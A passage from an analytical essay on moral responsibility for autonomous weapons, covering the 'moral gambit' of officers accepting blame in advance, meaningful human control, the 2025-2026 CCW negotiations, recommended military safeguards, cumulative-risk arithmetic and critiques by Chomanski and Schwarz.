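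Taddeo commented on the test in France 24's *'Civilians will be put in harm's way' expert warns* (2026), calling such systems "fully indiscriminate" because they would not tell a child from a combatant. The 2022 paper forbids these drones because they were meant to kill, but its reasons don't apply well to them. If Kokhanovskyy is right, the drones were indiscriminate but quite predictable, because they would attack whatever was in the area. The soldiers' deaths were also intended. The danger to civilians depends on whether any are nearby. The danger to soldiers trying to surrender is harder to avoid, since drones that attack everything would attack them too. That makes the test similar to Sparrow's original case.

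### Meaningful human control

Many critics of autonomous weapons want meaningful human control, which means that people understand and influence a weapon enough for its use of force to remain their own act. The war in Ukraine shows why this control is hard to keep. Jamming cuts the link between drone and pilot, and pilots have become prime targets, so both sides have reasons to build drones that need neither a link nor a pilot.

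Taddeo and Blanchard say that establishing control over autonomous weapons, whether called "effective", "appropriate" or "meaningful", has proved problematic, but they offer no theory of control themselves. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an influential account of control that sets two conditions. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. Under the tracing condition, it must be possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

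Neither condition requires anyone to steer the weapon or approve each strike. A weapon out of radio contact could meet both conditions, and someone who clicks "approve" every few seconds without time to think may have very little control in this sense. The Zaporizhzhia drone seems to have failed the tracking condition. It could respond to the appearance of propane tanks, but nothing in the reports suggests that it could respond to people standing near them. It may have met the tracing condition, because somebody chose the petrol station and presumably knew what the drone would look for there.

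Human control helps to preserve the intention and understanding on which fair responsibility depends. Tracking helps to keep a weapon's behaviour in line with what people intended, and tracing ensures that somebody understood what they were launching. But a weapon under good control can still do something that nobody foresaw, and the moral gambit concerns who is responsible for that. Better control leaves less for a volunteer to accept responsibility for. If control is poor, the volunteer is accepting responsibility for almost anything the weapon might do, and it becomes doubtful that they took the precautions the gambit requires. An army therefore cannot make up for weak control by finding an officer who is more willing to accept responsibility.

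The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots argued in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered to diplomats in Geneva, that "meaningful responsibility and accountability" are possible only with meaningful human control. This claim is too strong if it means that someone who gives up control escapes blame, because knowingly launching a weapon that nobody can control is itself blameworthy.

Kate Devitt, an Australian researcher on the ethics of military autonomy, suggested in 2023 that commanders could exercise control ahead of time through an "advance control directive". She modelled it on the advance care directive, in which patients write down which treatments they would accept if they became unable to decide. Before deployment, when there is time to think carefully, a commander would authorise what an autonomous system may do in operations too fast for human decisions, or so slow that nobody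 could stay attentive throughout.

Devitt's directive and the gambit both put the crucial decision before the launch, but the directive specifies what the weapon may do, whereas the gambit determines who takes the blame, including for things the directive never mentioned. A written directive could make the gambit more honest by recording what the commander had and had not considered. The medical comparison is weaker, first because a doctor reading a patient's directive can often tell that the patient never imagined the situation that has arisen, and a weapon may not be able to. The second reason is that commanders decide about other people's lives, while patients decide about their own bodies. Taddeo and Blanchard raise this second objection to the lethal gambit, and writing the decision down does not answer it.

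### Where the rules stand

Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts drafted elements of a possible agreement on these weapons. A December 2025 draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The draft diplomats considered in March 2026 stated that responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines, and Stop Killer Robots welcomed that sentence.

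A later draft came close to the narrower ban that the comparison with artillery supports. As the ICRC (2026) described it in August, the draft prohibited the use of lethal autonomous weapons if people cannot anticipate and limit their effects in an attack as the law requires, but it did not ban lethal autonomous weapons altogether. It also required human judgement and control, and called for the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

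The experts adopted a final version by consensus on 4 September. Their chair, Robert in den Bosch, said that this version still required control and human judgement and included measures on responsibility and accountability, according to the transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had introduced major changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged states to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control", but the chair's phrase attaches it only to judgement.

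States also disagree about what the requirement means. Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control is important but that each state should decide what form it takes. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye denied that the references to control and human judgement create any new legal standard or require constant direct control. Under these readings, an army could accept the text without changing much.

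The review conference in November 2026 was supposed to decide what to do with the text. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, but decisions needed consensus, and the United States and Russia were opposed. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that at about two in the morning on the last night, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been dropped. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the experts now have until 2028 to draft the instrument, and that states will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. Switzerland, which presided, called this a significant step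 forward. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz argued just before the conference that new rules must go beyond individual intent. The expert report covers human control before and during deployment, but once jamming cuts off contact with a drone, only what people did before launch can count as control, and it may be impossible to check what the drone's sensors detected. International criminal law generally requires intent tied to a specific attack, so a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted if a weapon kills unforeseeably while out of contact. Castellanos-Jankiewicz therefore wants enforceable duties for states that field unpredictable weapons and liability for the companies that build them, which the report does not mention.

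Castellanos-Jankiewicz uses Zaporizhzhia as an example, asking who intended those deaths when the operators had selected a category of target and not a victim. It is not the best example, because a prosecutor could focus on the choice of a petrol station. Deliberately attacking a civilian object is a war crime under the statute of the International Criminal Court even if the attacker does not mean to kill anyone. The argument is stronger for a drone that was sent against soldiers but killed civilians after its operators lost contact with it.

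Taddeo and Blanchard could accept these proposals as law, since they distinguish legal from moral responsibility and write only about the moral kind. A state can compensate a family, and a company can pay damages, without anyone showing that a particular person deserves blame. But a treaty that put every duty on states and companies would not narrow the responsibility gap.

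## What armed forces would have to do, and how it could fail

Taddeo and Blanchard argue that armed forces have duties of their own, because people cannot fairly accept responsibility for a weapon unless their institution helps them understand what they are accepting. They make eight recommendations for non-lethal autonomous weapons, in what they call a logical order, and say these are also relevant to the companies that supply the weapons. They do not always name the failure a recommendation is meant to prevent, but it is usually easy to infer.

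| Step | What the armed force does | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Interpretable models | Buys weapons whose AI people can understand directly | Officers trust an explanation that misdescribes the system |
| 2. Predictability | Works out with suppliers which features of the weapon and its setting make its targeting hard to predict, and improves them | The weapon springs surprises that testing could have prevented |
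| 3. Knowledge | Makes sure that those who decide on use understand both the technology and the theatre of operations | Someone accepts a risk they do not understand |
| 4. Traceability | Shows decision-makers how the weapon works and how the force developed and bought it, and passes on new information promptly | What engineers and operators know never reaches the officer who decides |
| 5. Justified use | Weighs risks against benefits, applies the principle of necessity and considers the safety of its own personnel | Officers use the weapon because it is there |
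| 6. Non-lethal effects | Studies the area, checks proportionality and adds safeguards such as a remote switch | A weapon meant for equipment kills people |
| 7. Redress | Identifies mistakes, assesses the damage and decides how to remedy it | Victims get someone to blame and nothing else |
| 8. Auditing | Audits the weapon and the processes for buying and deploying it | Failures recur, or the other steps exist only on paper |

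The first recommendation relies on a distinction between explainable and interpretable systems that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin drew in 2019. An explainable system is typically a black box with a separate explanation attached, often a simpler model that approximates what the black box does. The approximation can be wrong. An officer might read that a drone attacked a truck because of its radar mast, when the network had responded to the camouflage pattern. An interpretable model needs no separate explanation. Its designers restrict its form so that people can use it directly, or so that it respects known facts about its subject. For example, they might ensure that signs of a person near a truck can only lower the score that leads the weapon to attack.

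Weapons that find targets by camera mostly use neural networks, which are typically black boxes, so an army that strictly followed the recommendation on interpretability might find few such weapons to buy. Even an interpretable weapon can behave unexpectedly because of where the army uses it.

Some of the later steps are also weaker than they look. A remote switch needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam. Filler warns against confusing traceability with accountability. A complete log can show who approved a launch and what information they had, but not whether they thought about it. When a defence ministry provides redress by compensating a victim, it meets its own obligations for what its personnel decided, but the person who took the gambit remains to blame.

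### How small risks add up

Taddeo and Blanchard permit the gambit only if someone has calculated the risk of unintended deaths and there is a high level of assurance that the risk is as low as possible. An example with invented figures brings out what this leaves undecided. Suppose that an army has an autonomous system for disabling vehicles, and that each use carries a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing someone. If p is the chance per use and n the number of uses, the chance of at least one fatal use is:

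1 − (1 − p)^n

Here (1 − p)^n is the chance that no use is fatal. The chance of at least one fatal use is about 0.5 per cent over 10 uses and about 18 per cent over 400.

It therefore matters whether people take the gambit for each use or for a whole campaign. Taddeo and Blanchard say the responsibility covers whatever happens in "that specific operation", which could mean a single launch or several months of fighting. If forty officers each take the gambit for ten uses, each accepts a risk of 0.5 per cent, which may well seem reasonable. But across all 400 uses the army runs a risk of 18 per cent, which no individual has accepted. To avoid this, whoever approves the campaign should take the gambit for all 400 uses, while each officer still takes it for their own ten.

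The formula assumes that the risk stays the same and that the uses are independent. Neither is likely in a war, since copies of a weapon share their software and an enemy who discovers how to confuse it will do so again. The army also has to estimate p. Testers would need about 6,000 realistic trials without a death to be 95 per cent confident that p is no higher than 1 in 2,000, and a software update could force them to start again.

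Even the lowest achievable risk may be too high, and Taddeo and Blanchard leave the acceptable level to further work, in a footnote. Taddeo still treated it as an open question three years later. In a podcast with the retired British general Chris Deverell, the Oxford Internet Institute's *How Can AI Be Deployed Ethically in the Defence Sector?* (2025), Taddeo listed "How much predictability are we willing to accept?" among the questions that standards should settle.

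Deverell imagined a weapon with a 99 per cent chance of identifying its target correctly, then a 99 per cent chance of selecting the right means of attack, and then a 99 per cent chance of striking lawfully. Deverell called this sort of level better than humans and asked why an army should not use a weapon that reached it. The three figures multiply to about 97 per cent, so roughly three attacks in a hundred would go wrong somehow, and the chance of at least one failure in ten attacks would be about 26 per cent. Whether that is better than humans depends on how often humans fail, and Deverell gave no figure for that. But the comparison is the right one to make, because a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing someone looks much better if the alternative is to shell the vehicles with their drivers inside.

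### Whether anyone would face consequences

In *A Moral Bind?* (2023), Chomanski, a philosopher at Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań, asks what would happen if real armed forces adopted the recommendations. Chomanski imagines a high-ranking official called Jay who takes the gambit and follows all the rules, but the weapon unpredictably does serious damage. If Jay is morally responsible, Chomanski argues, then Jay should face some adverse consequence unless there are excellent reasons against it. The consequence need not be legal punishment and could be damage to Jay's career or reputation. Without such consequences, the prospect of blame gives the next official little reason to be careful. Chomanski concedes that responsibility would still have some effect, since Jay might feel it personally and outsiders might blame Jay even if the army did not.

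Chomanski doubts that the army would hold anyone responsible. On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including the aid worker Zemari Ahmadi and seven children. The Pentagon first said the strike was necessary to prevent an Islamic State attack on American troops, but admitted in September that it was a tragic mistake. A high-level investigation found no violation of law and left any discipline to commanders. Two senior commanders recommended punishing nobody, and in December the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, agreed.

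According to a 2014 Amnesty International report that Chomanski quotes, the problem is structural. The American system of military justice relied heavily on soldiers' own accounts of their actions, and commanders decided whether a case went to trial, even when it might call their own judgment into question. Since the end of 2023, independent military prosecutors have made that decision for murder and some other serious crimes, but this would not help much when investigators regard a strike as a lawful mistake. Chomanski also expects little outside pressure, because voters and politicians know little about military affairs and reporters depend on officials for access. Responsibility would then exist in name only, and armies would use the weapons too freely.

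Chomanski argues that the worry is general enough to apply even if Taddeo and Blanchard offer only a sketch. He also argues that their recommendations are clearly meant for imperfect institutions, not as an ideal to aim at, because auditors would be unnecessary if everyone behaved ideally. Both arguments are convincing. An army can write any rule into its manuals, and Taddeo and Blanchard give no reason to expect that its commanders would enforce the rules they recommend.

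The Kabul case is limited evidence because it is one strike by one country, with a drone under human control, and nobody had volunteered in advance to take the blame. A named volunteer would at least have made it harder to treat the mistake as no particular person's responsibility. If the investigators were right that everyone had acted lawfully and with reasonable care, perhaps nobody deserved punishment, as Kiener's dilemma about fault would imply. If they were wrong, the case supports Chomanski. Outsiders have trouble telling whether the investigators were right, which is a good argument for having someone independent of the chain of command carry out the audits in step 8. Taddeo and Blanchard do not specify who the auditors should be.

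### Whether fear of blame would stop justified uses

Chomanski's second criticism depends on accountability working. Critics of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have long argued that its officials are too cautious because people blame them for approving a dangerous drug but not for the deaths that occur while a good one waits for approval. Henry Miller, who led the FDA's review of genetically engineered insulin in the early 1980s, recalled being ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, fearing how such a quick approval would look if anything went wrong. Miller got the supervisor's boss to sign while the supervisor was on holiday.

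Chomanski imagines an officer, Kay, in a similar position. An ethics audit of an autonomous weapon is nearly finished when an opportunity to use the weapon arises. A risk-benefit analysis clearly favours using it, but internal rules and long practice discourage using systems under audit. Kay decides to wait. She will face no blame for waiting, even though using the weapon might have saved innocent lives, whereas she would face harsh blame if she launched it and something went wrong.

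Chomanski acknowledges that an army may be bolder than a drug regulator, because its purpose includes inflicting harm and its officers are used to risk. Chomanski therefore turns to a military example, Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces murdered around 8,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys in 1995 while United Nations peacekeepers were nearby. Chomanski does not claim that fear of blame was the main reason the peacekeepers failed to act, since their mandate arguably let them use lethal force only in self-defence. The argument relies more on later missions. The UN gave most of them permission to use force to protect civilians, but they hardly ever do. The international lawyers Cedric Ryngaert and Nico Schrijver wrote in 2015 that peacekeepers "fear penalties for action rather than for inaction".

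This evidence is thin, because Ryngaert and Schrijver list that fear alongside several other causes, including orders from the peacekeepers' own governments, slow decisions, poor information and too few troops. Inaction can also bring blame, as when the Dutch government resigned in 2002 over its part in the failure at Srebrenica. But the mechanism is plausible, and the gambit could make the problem worse in a way that Chomanski does not mention. Officers have to take the gambit only for autonomous weapons, so one who is afraid of it can order artillery against the same vehicles instead, and may kill more people as a result.

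The two criticisms are compatible, although they seem to conflict. The first describes what happens if accountability fails and the second what happens if it works, so an army that protected its generals and punished its operators could suffer from both. Chomanski can only speculate about why American commanders are so lenient while peacekeepers are so cautious, suggesting that peacekeepers are caught between the UN and their own governments. Chomanski wants to find out how the gambit affects the balance between wrongly using these weapons and wrongly holding back, not to abandon it. Auditors could help by reviewing decisions not to launch as well as launches.

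Neither Taddeo nor Blanchard appears to have published a reply, but Taddeo's remarks in the Oxford Internet Institute podcast suggest part of one. Taddeo said that uncertainty about personal liability for untested technology is one of the things slowing the military adoption of AI, and considered the slow pace healthy. Someone who thinks armies are more likely to move too fast than too slowly will not be very troubled by Kay's objection. Taddeo also said that a government's policy on military AI is no substitute for law with democratic legitimacy. Such a law would partly answer Chomanski's first criticism, because the army would no longer set all the rules itself, but someone would still have to be willing to enforce it.

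### Whom people blame

Accountability depends partly on what the public demands, and Kneer and Christen's *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024) offers some evidence of this from an experiment based on Sparrow's case of the surrendering soldiers. In their version, a general sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, but the pilot bombs a column of soldiers who are surrendering. The pilot was an experienced human in half the versions and an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions" in the other half. Kneer and Christen recruited 398 people online and kept 307 after checks on attention and language: 103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany. Each participant read one version and rated on a seven-point scale how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were, with separate questions for causal and moral responsibility.

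Participants thought the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. They held the human pilot more morally responsible than the machine, by about 0.6 standard deviations in the United States, 0.8 in Japan and 1.2 in Germany. The machine's average responsibility rating was still above the midpoint of the scale overall and in the United States and Germany, and close to the midpoint in Japan. These participants mostly did not "baulk" at the idea of a morally responsible robot, although Sparrow had written that people typically do.

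The general also received more of the blame for sending a machine than for sending a human pilot, with differences of 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations in all three countries. The general and the machine were therefore both blamed, and their combined blame was about the same as that of the general and the human pilot. Kneer and Christen describe this as a partial excuse for the human, which is true only in the sense that the general received less blame for the machine's crime than the human pilot did for the same crime.

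Other evidence suggests that a person who gives up supervision may bear a smaller share of the responsibility. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020), participants judged the supervisor of a completely autonomous system less responsible, and less deserving of punishment, than the supervisor of a supervised one. They judged the other people associated with the autonomous system more responsible.

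None of this settles who deserves blame. Himmelreich cannot count the general's high rating as proof that commanders are responsible, just as the machine's rating does not prove that machines are. Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, argues that the urge to punish someone for harm done by a robot cannot justify punishment when there is no clear candidate for blame. A survey can, however, test the many claims philosophers make about what people will do. If people readily blame machines, then when an army or a manufacturer wants to protect an officer, an obvious way to do so is to blame the machine. Kneer and Christen regard such deliberate misdirection as a serious threat. If people want to blame somebody whatever happens, they may also blame an officer who took every precaution.

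The experiment used a single story, and a machine that takes "its own decisions" may sound more like a person than a real weapon does. The experiment also did not test the gambit, because General Smith never accepted responsibility in advance. A version in which the general did would show whether a public promise draws blame away from the machine, as it would have to for the gambit to work in practice.

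### Is compliance the right question?

An army might overcome all these problems, follow the eight recommendations faithfully and still be doing something it should not. The political theorist Elke Schwarz (2026) raises roughly this concern in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, an essay for Ethics & International Affairs. Schwarz grants that work on responsible design and on requirements for each stage of a system's life is important. But it mostly concerns what a system needs in order to comply with the law, and not everything lawful is ethical. Schwarz fears that talk of "responsible AI" will leave ethical thinking about war with little substance. Schwarz would ask whether what people are doing now is likely to lead to a more violent future, rather than how to make instruments of violence comply with the law.

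Schwarz bases this on an older sense of responsibility. The word comes from the Latin for pledging something in return, so being responsible means answering to other people and treating everyone affected by the use of force as a human being, not a data point. This is close to the answerability Kiener proposed. It also shows a limit of the eight recommendations, which are almost entirely about what the army and its officers know, decide and record. Only redress concerns the people the weapon harms, and Taddeo and Blanchard do not say that those people should have any part in it.

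The objection applies only partly to Taddeo and Blanchard. They write about moral responsibility, not legal compliance, and they rule out lethal autonomous weapons however well an army manages them. But their procedure takes the weapon's existence for granted. Step 5 covers whether a use is justified, but nobody has to ask whether having the weapon will lead the army to use force more often. In the invented example, a death became far more likely only because the army used the weapon more. An army would be tempted to use a system 400 times if it is cheap, spares soldiers and is officially non-lethal.

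Schwarz's question is much harder to answer than whether an army has completed a checklist. Deverell thinks that military AI might deter wars as well as escalate them, and complains that people often assert one or the other as fact when nobody can check what would have happened otherwise. In the same conversation, Taddeo cited earlier research and said that we cannot really tell what part autonomous weapons will play in decisions to go to war. But an army does control how many times it uses them, so it could set a limit before a campaign begins and require anyone who wants to exceed it to justify the additional risk and accept responsibility for it.
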